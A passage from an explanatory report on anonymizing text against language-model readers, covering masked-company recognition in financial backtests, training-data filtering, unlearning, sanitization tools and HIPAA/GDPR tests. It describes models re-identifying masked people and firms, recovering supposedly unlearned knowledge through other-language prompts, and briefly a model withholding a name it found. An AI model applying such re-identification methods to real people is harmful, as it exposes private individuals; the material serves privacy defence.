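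Hiding the company names raised returns in the first period, when it should have lowered them if GPT-3.5 had been profiting from its memory of share prices. Glasserman and Lin conclude that the model's general knowledge of a company interfered with its assessment of the headline. For example, it rated the news that Pfizer would buy Allergan as bad for Allergan, whose shares then rose 6 percent, but rated it as good when Allergan's name was hidden. The deal collapsed months later, and the model may have remembered that.

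The evidence for this explanation is weak. Only the 3.10-point gain on Thomson Reuters headlines in the first period is clearly larger than chance would produce. (The paper's text gives this gain as 4.37 points, but that is the difference between the standard deviations.) The experiment also measured profits, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5 still recognized the companies. Some would have been easy to recognize, because the software masked only the company in question. One headline about the chipmaker Xilinx became "AMD's Stock Sinks, Blahblahblah Soars", followed by a mention of merger talks, which is enough for anyone who remembers the merger to fill in the name.

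### Recognizing a masked company

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested recognition directly using earnings calls, in which a company's managers discuss its results with investors. They had a language model mask the names, numbers, places and dates in the chief executive's opening remarks, then asked GPT-4o to name the company.

| Companies | Calls correctly identified (%) |
|---|---|
| Apple, Meta and Microsoft | 100 |
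| Alphabet, Nvidia, Tesla and Amazon | 85 to 94 |
| Large companies | 66 |
| Medium-sized companies | 41 |
| Small companies | 31 |

In one case, GPT-4o identified the furniture maker Ethan Allen from remarks about production bottlenecks, a large order that the customer had delayed, and a retail network with design centres. It also gave the right quarter and year.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues masked these calls with a method called entity neutering, but its inventors report almost the opposite result. Engelberg, Manela, Mullins and Vulicevic describe the method in an abstract published by the Universidad de Chile. One language model masks the identifying words and paraphrases the text, and a second model tries to name the company. The first model keeps rewriting the text until the second fails. When more than 500,000 news articles were treated this way, ChatGPT and other models named the right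 company no more often than chance.

The length of the text explains much of the disagreement. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested single masked headlines, and GPT-4o named the right company in 7.5 percent of cases for the largest firms. Always naming the company with the most headlines would have scored 7.0 percent, so a single masked headline revealed almost nothing. Their own comparison is with random guessing, which would score 1.4 percent. When GPT-4o saw at least ten masked headlines about a company from the same month, it identified 56 percent of the largest firms. Each headline added a small clue, and an earnings call contains many more clues.

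The amount of rewriting probably mattered too. The Ethan Allen remarks still contained whole sentences about backlogs and design centres, which suggests that nobody had rewritten them until a model failed to recognize the company. But even the full procedure stops as soon as one particular model fails, and a stronger model may identify the company from clues that the first one missed.

The masking tool also makes a large difference. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, masked 7,382 earnings calls with three tools and had GPT-4o-mini guess the companies. It identified 82 percent when a small name-recognition program did the masking, 57 percent with a larger program, and 19 percent with a language model. The small program sometimes left the word "Apple" in place, so GPT-4o-mini could identify some companies without inference. The language model masked the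 smallest share of the words but hid the companies best, presumably because it could pick out the words that gave them away. It also cut some transcripts short, which would have removed further clues.

All of these calls took place after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. A model can therefore identify a company from a text that was not in its training data, using what it learned in training about the company's business.

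More recent models also recognize masked companies. Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, tested models that answer fixed questions with probabilities instead of text. They removed names, dates and price movements from news about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, but still gave the models each company's sector and which of three size groups it belonged to. With 11 sectors, those two facts alone narrow 500 companies to about 15 on average. When choosing among four companies from the same sector, the commercial models were right 62 to 74 percent of the time. An open model scored 32 percent, barely better than the 28 percent achievable without reading the news. Choosing from four names is much easier than naming a company unaided, so these scores aren't comparable with those for earnings calls.

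### What recognition reveals

Recognizing a company spoils a backtest only if the model also remembers, or can work out, what happened to its shares. Dehkordi and colleagues found some signs that memory was not driving their results. The commercial models' forecasts matched how share prices moved overnight, but not during the trading day. The open model showed the same pattern, although it hardly recognized the companies. Restoring the names didn't improve the forecasts of the one commercial model they checked. Dehkordi and colleagues acknowledge that none of this rules out memory. In October 2026 they registered a cleaner test, on news published after the models' release, but they had not run it when their paper came out.

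Lopez-Lira and colleagues take the stricter view that masking may have failed even if the model can't name the company, because the industry or the state of the economy could still lead it to the outcome. To remove more clues, they had GPT-4o reduce each headline to one sentence about its likely effect on the business. News of Amazon launching its Kindle in Mexico became a statement that a firm could gain revenue from new consumers in "location x".

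GPT-4o still named Apple for 46 percent of the sentences about Apple. It also named Apple for 39 percent of sentences based on Apple headlines from after its training ended, and it named Nvidia for only 0.6 percent of Nvidia's. A model that tends to answer "Apple" when it can't identify the company would produce a similar pattern. This makes the 46 percent figure doubtful as proof that the model could still recall what it had learned about Apple, which is how Lopez-Lira and colleagues interpret it.

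Masking can also remove information that the model needs. Wu and colleagues give the example of a $10 million annual income, which would be a disaster for Apple but might be a triumph for a company that had never made a profit. A model can't tell these cases apart when the name and the figure are masked. They had models rate how positive each earnings call was, then used the ratings and other data about the company to explain the share price that day. With GPT-4o's ratings, this explained 13.1 percent of the variation in price without masking and 10.8 percent after masking by the larger name-recognition program.

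The language model that hid the companies best did little harm by this measure. Its masking weakened the link between GPT-4o-mini's ratings and share prices by about 2 percent, compared with 6 percent for the larger program. With entity neutering, ratings of the original and rewritten articles likewise agreed more than 90 percent of the time, though that figure covers only articles in which the company had become unrecognizable.

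A researcher can instead leave the names in and measure the bias. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) proposes a statistical test for this. If a model's forecasts are better on material it shows more signs of having seen in training, part of its apparent skill is probably memory.

### Facts pieced together from training data

Masking a prompt does not remove facts the model learned in training. A developer could instead remove every statement of a fact from the training data, but a model may be able to infer the fact from the remaining data.

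In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) further trained existing OpenAI models on statements of the distance between real cities and a place identified only by a code. When asked what the place was, the models could answer "Paris", even though the prompt contained none of the distances and the models wrote out no reasoning.

The data was sufficient because each distance narrows down where the city can be. If a city is 340 kilometres from London, it lies on a circle around London. If it is also 1,050 kilometres from Madrid, it must be at one of the two points where that circle crosses a second one around Madrid. A distance of about 1,110 kilometres from Rome rules out one of those points and leaves Paris. No single statement reveals the city, and none contains a word that a filter could sensibly block.

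The city test was one of five tasks. Another was to work out from individual coin tosses whether a coin was biased. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. In some cases, a model trained on the examples could state the hidden fact, but a model given similar examples in its prompt could not.

The inference was easier in these experiments than it would be with ordinary training data. All of the added statements about the coded city pointed to the same answer, and the distances were exact. The model had also already learned where Paris is, so it only had to match the code with that city. Clues to a censored fact would normally be scattered among billions of unrelated documents, and some would be wrong. Treutlein and colleagues found the ability unreliable, especially in smaller models that had to learn complex patterns.

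*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tested a related ability in a newer model, GPT-4o. The researchers trained it on descriptions of invented chatbots but not on any of their conversations. When later shown replies typical of these chatbots, GPT-4o could work out the name of at least one, but not all of them. This task differs from locating a city, but the result suggests that a newer model can also connect what it sees with facts it met separately in training.

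### Leaving whole documents out

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed documents about biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. A blocklist first flagged documents that contained listed technical terms, and a trained classifier then selected which of those to remove. A listed word alone was therefore not enough to remove a document, whereas it was for the C4 collection.

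The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge but did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. They resisted this training more than ten times as well as models whose developers had added safeguards after training. This resistance matters most for models that anyone can download, because their users can retrain them.

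This result doesn't necessarily contradict the city experiment, because the two removed different amounts of evidence. Treutlein and colleagues withheld the city's name but supplied many precise clues. The filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed whole documents, along with most of the indirect clues they contained. General biology also doesn't imply specialist technical details in the way that three distances imply a location. A much larger model might still infer more from the remaining biology than these small ones did, so we can't conclude from this result that filtering would work equally well for frontier models.

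Even careful filtering of the training data doesn't stop a model from using information it gets later. When the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, the filtered models could use it, and a model with a search tool could look it up. A developer who filters the training data therefore also has to control what the model can look up.

### Making a trained model forget

Retraining a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove knowledge from a trained one, which they call unlearning. In an early experiment, described in *Who's Harry Potter?*, Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make a small Llama 2 model forget the Harry Potter books. They replaced names and terms from the books with generic ones and had the model continue the altered text. Those continuations approximated what a model that had never read the books would write. They then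 trained the model to continue the original text in a similar way.

| Subject of the prompt | Before unlearning | After unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter's identity | The main character in J.K. Rowling's novels | An actor, writer and director from Britain |
| His two best friends | Ron and Hermione | A dragon and a cat that can talk |
| Where Ron and Hermione went | Their common room at school, where Harry was sitting | A park, for a game of basketball |

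Other researchers soon recovered knowledge of the books from the model. *The Boy Who Survived* (2024) reports repeated references to Harry Potter in fewer than a dozen trials. For *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (2024), researchers gave the model questions in Russian about the characters. Its answers described Harry Potter as a fictional character from J.K. Rowling's novels and correctly placed Dumbledore in the series. The unlearning had changed the model's answers in English without removing the knowledge.

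The altered answers also contradicted each other. In examples from *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), the model's answers attributed *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* to a writer called Chris Moriarty, but elsewhere denied that a Harry Potter series existed. They also denied that Rowling had written the books. A model whose training data never mentioned the books would have no basis for these denials, so a clumsy removal can itself hint at what is missing.

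Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that outsiders can't tell from a model's answers whether it has forgotten something, because a model that has lost a fact can give the same replies as one that has learned to hide it. Checking requires examining the model's internal workings, though further training can expose some hidden knowledge. The comparison in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that safeguards added after training often leave much of that knowledge in place.

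In *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, Merchant and Levy train one small model on the information to be forgotten and another on the information to be kept. They use the two to adjust the probability of each possible next token as a large model writes. They report that this removes both exact wording and general knowledge of the content. The method could be useful in a backtest, where the researcher controls the software. But the large model itself is unchanged, so anyone who can run it without the adjustment can still get the knowledge.

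Even perfect unlearning would leave a model with most of what it needs to rebuild a concept. A model that had lost all knowledge of Harry Potter would still have the concepts of orphans, wizards and boarding schools. If a user described the character in a paragraph, the model could discuss him and write new stories about him. Removing those concepts too would ruin the model for other purposes. *Deep Ignorance* provides the best evidence, because its models could use specialist information from a prompt although they had never learned it.

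The argument doesn't extend to arbitrary names, though. A description of a wizard's clever school friend doesn't imply that she is called Hermione.

### When removal holds

Whether a removed fact stays hidden depends largely on how many independent traces of it remain. Traces are independent if removing one leaves the others usable. Ten copies of the same article count as roughly one, because a filter that recognizes the article can delete every copy. A company's product, its rival's name and a delayed order are separate traces, so an editor has to find each one.

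Masking can work well when it leaves very few clues. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested models as share traders in the Chinese market, giving them only past prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from these data. They replaced company identifiers and dates with codes, which they shuffled between runs. When ten leading models tried to identify the companies from 200 samples, none was right more than 3.0 percent of the time with its first guess or 10.2 percent with five guesses.

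That is better than chance but far below the rates for earnings calls. Five random guesses among the index's 300 companies would succeed about 1.7 percent of the time. Masking also changed how the models behaved. One model recommended a share as a "defensive blue-chip" when the identifier was visible, although the rest of its input was only numbers. When Zhu and colleagues hid the identifiers, it declined to trade in all 25 trials.

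Distinctive numbers can also reveal a name. *Epistemic Blinding* (2026) warns that market value and sector together identify most of the largest companies, and that a mutation rate of 42 percent in bowel cancer points to the gene KRAS. *CAME* (2026), a study of revenue forecasts, replaced each company's name with "Entity X" but kept its exact revenue history, currency and financial periods. It therefore says the masking reduces clues to the company's identity but doesn't guarantee that a model can't recognize it.

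How much the model has memorized about a company also matters. In *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026), a model recalled how well-known shares such as Apple and Nvidia had performed but did little better than chance on obscure or recently listed ones. The same masking therefore protects a test on small companies better than a test on famous ones. For a famous company, the safest backtest uses news from after the model's training ended, because the model can recognize the company but can't have memorized what happened next.

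## Sanitizing text against a reader who knows the world

Removing names leaves most of the clues that a language model uses. A publisher who wants better protection has to change more of the text, and each change may remove something that an honest reader needs. The smallest step is to mask more words. After that, a publisher can make details vaguer, make them false, rewrite whole passages or add random noise.

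### Masking more words

In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that detects private details and is small enough to run on a laptop. It uses the words on both sides of each token, which helps it distinguish a private person from a public figure. It looks for eight kinds of detail: names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. OpenAI reports that, on a large artificial benchmark, the model found 98 percent of the details (recall) and 94 percent of what it flagged was correct (precision). On one specialist collection, its combined score for precision and recall was 54 percent, but further training on a small amount of similar text raised this to 96 percent.

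None of the eight categories covers occupations or events, so Privacy Filter would not mask "the only vet in" in the Skelby sentence. OpenAI (2026) warns in the model card against treating the tool as a guarantee of anonymity. It can miss uncommon names and initials, it may perform worse in languages other than English, and users can't change what it masks without retraining it. OpenAI recommends human review for medical, legal and government text. The tool can also mask too much. In OpenAI's example, it masks a product's launch date, although the date category is meant for dates that identify a private person.

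A publisher can also run several detectors and replace everything that any of them flags. *The Text Beside the Image* (Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 detectors on four collections and recommends a combination of 13.

| Collection | Words in people's names caught (%) | Harmless words left alone (%) |
|---|---|---|
| German hospital letters | 99.98 | 86.9 |
| English court judgments | 99.6 | 85.0 |
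| News and other text in English, Chinese and Arabic | 93.5 | 93.2 |
| Company emails | 99.1 | 62.4 |

The combination missed one of 2,800 mentions of people in the 400 hospital letters. This is among the best results for any kind of redaction. In a newsletter post about the study, Maier (2026) concludes that, with enough detectors, pseudonymizing clinical text "has become very safe".

The result supports that conclusion for names, but not for other information that could identify a patient. The researchers had inserted the names into letters that were already de-identified, so the test was partly artificial. They left dates in the text and did not count them as failures, yet 9.5 percent of the letters still contained an identifier. None of the attacks used web search or hospital records. One attack was designed to link letters about the same patient, but it succeeded only 2.7 percent of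 the time on the unmodified letters, so its failure on the processed ones is weak evidence of protection.

The emails are a better test because the same people appear in many of them. A program compared the words around each name and tried to pick the right person from 3,697. It succeeded 72 percent of the time on the original emails and 0.9 percent after replacement, or 3.9 percent if the attacker had labelled examples to train on. When Maier and colleagues replaced only what at least two detectors flagged, the names left visible rose from 152 to 1,816, and the program's success rate rose from 0.9 to 5.1 percent. They therefore advise working on finding more identifiers instead of on cleverer replacements. But the 13 detectors also changed 38 percent of the harmless words in the emails.

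Masking does little to reduce a text's usefulness when the reader's question doesn't depend on the masked details. In *Redakto*, Saha, Röhr and Bießmann (2026) trained three models to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. The models scored 0.84 to 0.86 on the original texts and 0.82 to 0.86 on masked ones, although the texts contained 86 private details on average. Masking would matter much more to a historian who wanted to know which police station the applicant was held in.

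### Making details vaguer

Generalization replaces a detail with a broader one that is still true. "Skelby" might become "a northern town", and "58" might become "in her fifties". The hard part is deciding how vague to make each replacement.

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (Pilán, Manzanares-Salor and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to choose how specific each replacement should be. The model first lists several truthful replacements for a detail, ordered from specific to vague. For Skelby, these might be "a market town in North Yorkshire", "a northern town" and "a town". The model then tries to guess the original from each replacement and the rest of the document. If it guesses "Skelby" from the first but not from the second, the software uses "a northern town", the most informative replacement that prevents a correct guess.

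On court judgments from the Text Anonymization Benchmark, this raised the risk of re-identification by less than one percentage point compared with deleting the details entirely. But the guessing model had only 7 billion parameters, and a stronger one might recover details that it couldn't. The test also measures whether the model can guess a particular word, not whether it can identify the person. A description like "a vet in her fifties in a northern town who twice reported a leak at a factory" may fit only one woman, even though it contains no precise detail.

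Dates need care because a doctor may need to know how far apart two events were. *MedDeID enables locally governed clinical-text de-identification from real or synthetic training data* (2026) describes software that replaces dates and ages in medical notes with less identifying values. If a note mentions only a month or a season, the software shifts that period as a range of dates, so the result doesn't suggest an exact day that the doctor never recorded.

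### False details that hide the missed ones

Suppose anonymization software misses one of the twenty names in a report. If it masks the other nineteen, the name that remains is obviously real. If it replaces them with invented names, a reader who picks one at random will find the real name only one time in twenty. Privacy researchers call this hiding in plain sight. It works less well if the software misses only some mentions of a name, because a reader may notice that two differently named people have the same job and sister.

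The invented details also have to fit their sentences. Models like BERT fill a gap one token at a time, but most names and addresses are longer than one token. *Multi-Token Completion for Text Anonymization* (Madaan, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model with about 135,000 whole phrases from Wikipedia added to its vocabulary, so that it can choose a complete replacement in one step. A hospital or court could run the model on its own computers. When people with legal jobs compared four methods, they picked this one as best 34 percent of the time and worst 18 percent of the time.

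The privacy check was much smaller. Four of the researchers read 40 sentences and found that none of this method's replacements gave away the original. They did not test whether someone could identify the people from the rest of the text.

False details can also mislead honest readers. In one of Madaan and colleagues' examples, the model changed "23 October 1996" to "30 June" in a sentence about when interest started to run, which would change the amount owed. Pilán and colleagues similarly warn against replacing a broken arm with bird flu. Such text may still be good enough for training software to summarize rulings, but not for a lawyer who relies on the rulings.

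A researcher who follows one person through several documents needs that person to have the same false name in all of them. Maier and colleagues' software made each false name from the real one with a secret key, but it treated "Weber" and "Kay Weber" as different people. In the emails, a person's false name changed between documents 38 percent of the time.

False names may also interfere with a model's memory. Maier and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a sanitized text and ten candidate names, so guessing at random would be right 10 percent of the time. On court judgments, the model picked the right person 34 percent of the time when the text contained "[PERSON]" and 11 percent when it contained a false name. On the hospital letters, which are not freely available, it did no better than chance with either "[PERSON]" or a false name. A false name probably steers the model away from a person it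 remembers.

An attacker can easily undo this advantage by changing every false name back to "[PERSON]". For all 1,268 court judgments, this produced exactly the same text as masking.

### Rewriting until the attacker fails

*Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) uses an attacking model to guide the rewriting. The publisher first lists the facts to hide, such as location, occupation and sex. One model reads the text, tries to infer each fact and explains which words gave it away. A second model uses these explanations to rewrite the relevant passages. The first model then attacks the new version without seeing the earlier ones. These steps repeat until the attacker can no longer infer any of the facts, or until a fixed number of rounds is reached.

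An invented social media post shows how this might work:

| Round | Text | What the attacker infers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The one o'clock gun made me jump again at lunch. I still have thirty reports to write before parents' evening, and my husband thinks I finish work at half past three. | Edinburgh, where the castle fires a gun at one o'clock; a teacher, from the reports and parents' evening; probably a woman, from "my husband" |
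| 2 | A loud noise made me jump again at lunch. I still have thirty reports to write this week, and my partner thinks I finish work at half past three. | Still a teacher, because thirty reports suggest a class and the working day ends early |
| 3 | A loud noise made me jump again at lunch. I still have a lot of paperwork this week, and my partner thinks I finish early. | Nothing definite |

A tool that masks names and places would remove little from the original post except perhaps the times. The loop removes the clues and leaves a natural-sounding complaint about work, but someone studying teachers' workloads could no longer use the post.

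Staab and colleagues tested the loop on the comments of 426 Reddit users. GPT-4 inferred 86.7 percent of the personal facts correctly from the original comments, and 66.3 percent after masking with Microsoft's Azure service. It inferred 45.3 percent after three rounds of the loop and 41.6 percent after five. When GPT-4 rewrote the comments for five rounds without the attacker's feedback, about 10 percentage points more of the facts were still inferable.

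Many of the facts that GPT-4 could still infer after three rounds were broad. It named the right country 46 percent of the time, but the right city only 1.3 percent of the time. Some of its correct guesses relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that someone who writes about lipstick is a woman, and rewriting can't prevent those guesses without changing what the text is about.

People also preferred the rewritten text. In one study, 50 participants judged 93 percent of the rewritten samples usable in an online conversation, compared with 37 percent of those masked by Azure. Each round cost less than 3.5 cents per comment. *GRASP* (2026) extends the idea by training a single model to rewrite the text, attack it and judge how much meaning survives.

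Staab and colleagues acknowledge that the loop offers no guarantee against a stronger attacker or one with background documents. It also hides only the facts on its list, which is a serious weakness.

### Noise with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy limits what any reader can learn, however capable. In the version for single words, software replaces each word with another one chosen partly at random. For any two possible originals, x and x′, and any replacement z, the strict form of the rule is:

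P(z | x) ÷ P(z | x′) ≤ e^ε

The number ε (epsilon) is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means more noise. Suppose a reader thinks a hidden town is equally likely to be Skelby or Arnby. If ε is 1, seeing the replacement can make one town at most 2.7 times as likely as the other, so the reader can be at most 73 percent sure. If ε is 3, the limit is 95 percent, and if ε is 10, it is 99.995 percent.

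This protection weakens quickly over a whole document. Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, explain that the budgets of the individual words add up. The Skelby sentence has 25 words, so a budget of 3 per word gives a total of 75. The limit on the odds is then e^75, or about 4 followed by 32 zeros, which is no limit in practice. Most tools for text also use a looser rule that gives less protection the more two words differ in meaning, so a reader may be able to tell "vet" from "plumber" more easily than from "doctor".

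Replacing words one at a time keeps the length of the text and leaves clues in the words that remain. *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization* (2024) describes attacks that use the surrounding context to recover the original words more successfully than earlier methods. Meisenbacher and colleagues found that trying to reconstruct a noisy text with a language model sometimes made it easier to attack, but in other cases made it both harder to attack and more readable. They suggest that publishers run this step themselves before releasing the text.

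### Counting people instead of words

*RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a reader can still identify a person after a tool has sanitized a text about them. Most evaluations instead count how many details the tool removes, even though a date of birth is much more likely to identify someone than their sex is. The researchers took combinations of traits such as birth date, occupation and state from US census data and added invented names, phone numbers and other direct identifiers. They had GPT-4.1 write medical conversations, meetings and chatbot sessions involving these people, then ran 12 sanitization tools on the text.

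GPT-4.1 then tried to infer the details. A person counted as identified if GPT-4.1 recovered a direct identifier, or enough traits to narrow the US population to an estimated group of fewer than five people. The table gives the percentage of people identified when the details were in standard form, in an unusual form such as slang or odd formatting, or only implied.

| Treatment | Standard form | Unusual form | Only implied |
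|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98 | 32 |
| Azure | 22 | 33 | 21 |
| Presidio | 41 | 77 | 30 |
| GPT-4.1 with a masking prompt from Anthropic | 26 | 58 | 19 |
| Average of the 12 tools | 44 | 69 | 28 |
| Rewriting loop with the exact list of details | 2 | 18 | 18 |
| Rewriting loop with a third of the list | 44 | 64 | 22 |
| Rewriting loop with Presidio's general list | 56 | 84 | 26 |

The tools left implied details mostly unprotected, lowering the average risk only from 32 to 28 percent. The 32 percent depends on how much GPT-4.1 could infer, so a stronger attacker might identify more people. Each figure comes from only 100 people, which makes differences of a few points unreliable. Krčo and colleagues also chose people whose traits made them easy to single out, so the rates do not apply to the general population.

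Azure had the lowest risk of the 12 tools partly because it deleted a lot of harmless text. Presidio did much worse outside English. In a smaller test with details in standard form, its rate rose from 48 percent in English to 88 percent in Spanish and 86 percent in Chinese, while GPT-4.1's stayed at about 25 percent.

The loop was the best defence when it had the right list of details, but otherwise it did no better than ordinary tools. But publishers rarely know beforehand which detail will matter, such as an unusual job or a reported leak.

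### Defences against an attacker with web search

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, try to solve this problem by first having a model with web search look for identifying details. Their system, AURA, runs the rewriting loop with the resulting longer list and compares the output with the original to find which passages changed. It then writes several new versions of only those passages and picks the version from which an attacking model can infer the least, breaking ties by the amount of useful content.

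AURA and other defences were tested on 53 of the Anthropic interviews whose speakers an earlier attack had identified. Three models with web search then tried to identify the speakers again. To measure how useful the text remained, another model checked whether a reader could still connect facts about a speaker's background with what the speaker had said.

| Defence | Speakers identified, out of 53 | Useful information kept (%) |
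|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6 |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5 |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0 |
| Rewriting loop | 10 to 12 | 66.3 |
| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72.0 to 76.1 |
| Noise, ε = 10 per token | 0 | 0.0 |
| Noise, ε = 140 per token | 4 to 10 | 59.3 |

Most of AURA's extra protection came from the longer list. When AURA used the loop's original list of eight attributes and the same underlying model, the attackers identified 8 to 14 speakers, about as many as with the loop itself. The detailed instructions did worse than the brief ones, probably because they also specified what to preserve.

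In the noise results, the formal guarantee had little to do with practical protection. A budget of 10 per token lets the odds change by a factor of 22,000, which is already a weak guarantee, yet nobody could identify the speakers because the noise had destroyed the text. With a budget of 140, the guarantee was meaningless, and the text was still less useful than the loop's version.

AURA's results are promising, but they come from only 53 transcripts and three attacking models. One of those models identified six or seven speakers while another identified at most two, so a defence that works against one model may fail against another.

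### Protecting secrets other than identity

Companies and governments also redact plans, prices and negotiations, which a list of personal details doesn't cover. *RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) contains 514 student essays, company emails and government emails, along with 187 rules about what to keep secret. It divides the content of the texts into 8,053 short statements, including some that a reader could only infer. Each model had to remove the statements that broke a rule and keep the rest. The table gives the percentages of secret statements removed and other statements kept, in that order, for four of the 11 models.

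| Model | Masking | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39 / 80 | 72 / 49 | 77 / 46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 42 / 76 | 63 / 57 | 81 / 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45 / 78 | 60 / 69 | 69 / 56 |
| Qwen3 4B | 52 / 73 | 64 / 59 | 76 / 44 |

Masking left about half or more of the secrets in place, whichever model chose the words to mask. Rewriting removed more secrets, but also much of the harmless content. GPT-5-mini scored highest on secrecy, at 81 percent, but kept little more than a third of everything else. Qwen3 4B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer, performed close to the level of much larger models.

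Some of this loss is unavoidable because secret and harmless statements overlap. In one email, a trader asks how to finance a 134-unit apartment complex. The list for this email includes two nearly identical statements about using a "forward commitment" to reduce how much investors must put in. If a rule makes only one of them secret, no rewrite can remove it and keep the other.

### What a publisher can do

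Before release, a publisher can test the text by attacking it with strong models that have web search. The publisher should use more than one model, because on the same interviews masked by Presidio, GPT-5.1 identified 26 speakers and GPT-5.4-mini identified 40. *AgentDoxx* found that a model may come across a name and then withhold it, so the publisher should also read the search results. The test itself can leak information, since a search for "only vet Skelby leak" shows the search company the connection between the vet and the leak.

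If the attackers identify nobody in a random sample of 100 documents, the true identification rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, or 300 people in a collection of 10,000 documents, each about a different person. The result also applies only to current models, and a publisher can't recall copies of a public file when better models arrive.

Human reviewers can then focus on the passages that the attack used. Li and colleagues suggest using the passages that AURA masks to locate the risks, so that a person can decide how to edit each passage.

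If the text is still risky, the publisher can share it only with researchers who sign an agreement, or let them work with it on the publisher's computers. Madaan and colleagues point out that such agreements serve only a small group and do not rule out misuse or accidental leaks. But the agreements limit who can try an attack, and the publisher can withdraw access later. Li and colleagues also recommend telling participants about the remaining risk, which is most useful before they agree to an interview.

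Some texts identify people through their subject matter, and any edit that prevented this would also remove the reason to publish them. The Skelby inquiry, for example, could report that the works had received two warnings about the leak but withhold the vet's testimony.

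## The legal tests for anonymous text

Privacy law usually stops applying to a text once it is anonymous. Krčo and colleagues list the European Union, California, Brazil and Singapore among the places where this is true. Some legal tests require a publisher to remove particular kinds of words, while others require that nobody is likely to identify the people in the text. A better language model doesn't affect whether the words have been removed, but it can make identification much more likely.

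### Two routes for American health records

In the United States, HIPAA's health-privacy rules give a hospital two ways to de-identify a record. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* calls them Safe Harbor and Expert Determination.

Under Safe Harbor, the hospital removes 18 types of identifier, including names, most places smaller than a state, and dates more precise than a year. It must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining text could identify the patient. Under Expert Determination, a specialist must conclude that the risk of a recipient identifying the patient is very small. Ochs and Habernal note that this route accepts some risk if identification would take enough effort. CancerLinQ, a large collection of electronic health records, uses Expert Determination.

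An invented note shows what Safe Harbor can miss:

> A 52-year-old teacher from Vermont was treated in 2021 for depression and heavy drinking. In 2019 she fell through the ice on a lake while rescuing two pupils. She says the press attention became unbearable after she refused a medal from the governor.

The hospital has removed the teacher's name, the school, the lake and the exact dates. The rules let it keep her age, her state and the years, and they don't list occupations, rescues or medals. The last item on the list covers any other unique characteristic, and a careful lawyer might apply it to the medal, but software that looks for the other 17 types would leave the note as it is. A model with web search could look for a Vermont teacher who refused a medal after an ice rescue and would probably find her name in a local newspaper, so whoever ran the search would learn about her drinking.

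The actual-knowledge condition might prevent the release. A Mondaq summary of the HHS guidance gives the example of a patient who is the former president of a state university, and explains that the same condition decides whether a hospital must redact details in free text. A records clerk would therefore have to remove more of the note if they remembered the rescue, but could release the note as it is if they had never heard of the rescue. The condition gives a hospital little reason to test its notes with a model, because a hospital that never runs the search doesn't know what it would find.

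An expert has to consider what recipients can do, which now includes using a model with web search. HIPAA sets no figure for a "very small" risk, so experts might disagree about whether the 0.34 percent success rate from the attack on New York patient notes is acceptable.

### Means "reasonably likely to be used"

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), information is anonymous if it doesn't relate to a person whom someone has identified or could identify by means "reasonably likely to be used". The GDPR has no list of words to remove. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, explained this test in its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*.

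The chance of identification must be insignificant, though not necessarily zero. A publisher can disregard a method that is impossible or illegal, or that takes disproportionate time, money and labour. Language models make the last of these harder to argue. The web-searching agent that named Hacker News users cost only a few dollars per attempt, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make attacks and the gathering of public clues even cheaper.

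The EDPB also considers a business able to identify people if it lacks the skill but could easily hire someone who has it. Renting a model is easier than hiring an investigator. The EDPB warns against assuming that nobody has a motive to identify people. It generally assumes that people obey the law, unless there is evidence of a concrete risk that they won't. It gives contracts less weight than laws, so a chatbot company's terms of use would not be enough to rule out an attack.

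A wild guess doesn't count as identification. The EDPB gives the example of someone who tries to infer every employee's salary and gets one right, but can't tell which. Similarly, if only one of a model's 100 guesses at a name is right, and nobody can tell which, the guesses don't make the text personal data. They could if the model's most confident answers are usually correct, because its confidence then helps show which names are right. Calibration therefore matters legally as well as technically.

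However, one reliable identification is enough. If ten rulings in a collection of 10,000 identified someone, the EDPB would treat the whole collection as containing personal data unless the court handled those ten separately. An American expert might call the same risk of one in 1,000 very small.

Under the EDPB's three checks, data is safely anonymous if it contains no unique record of a person, nobody can link it to other data about the same person, and nobody can infer anything specific and meaningful about an individual from it. Narrative text will rarely pass the first check, because hardly any two witness statements contain the same facts. Data that fails a check may still be anonymous, but the publisher then has to examine whether anyone could really single out the person. For most documents, the answer will depend on who might try and what else they know.

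### Whose means count

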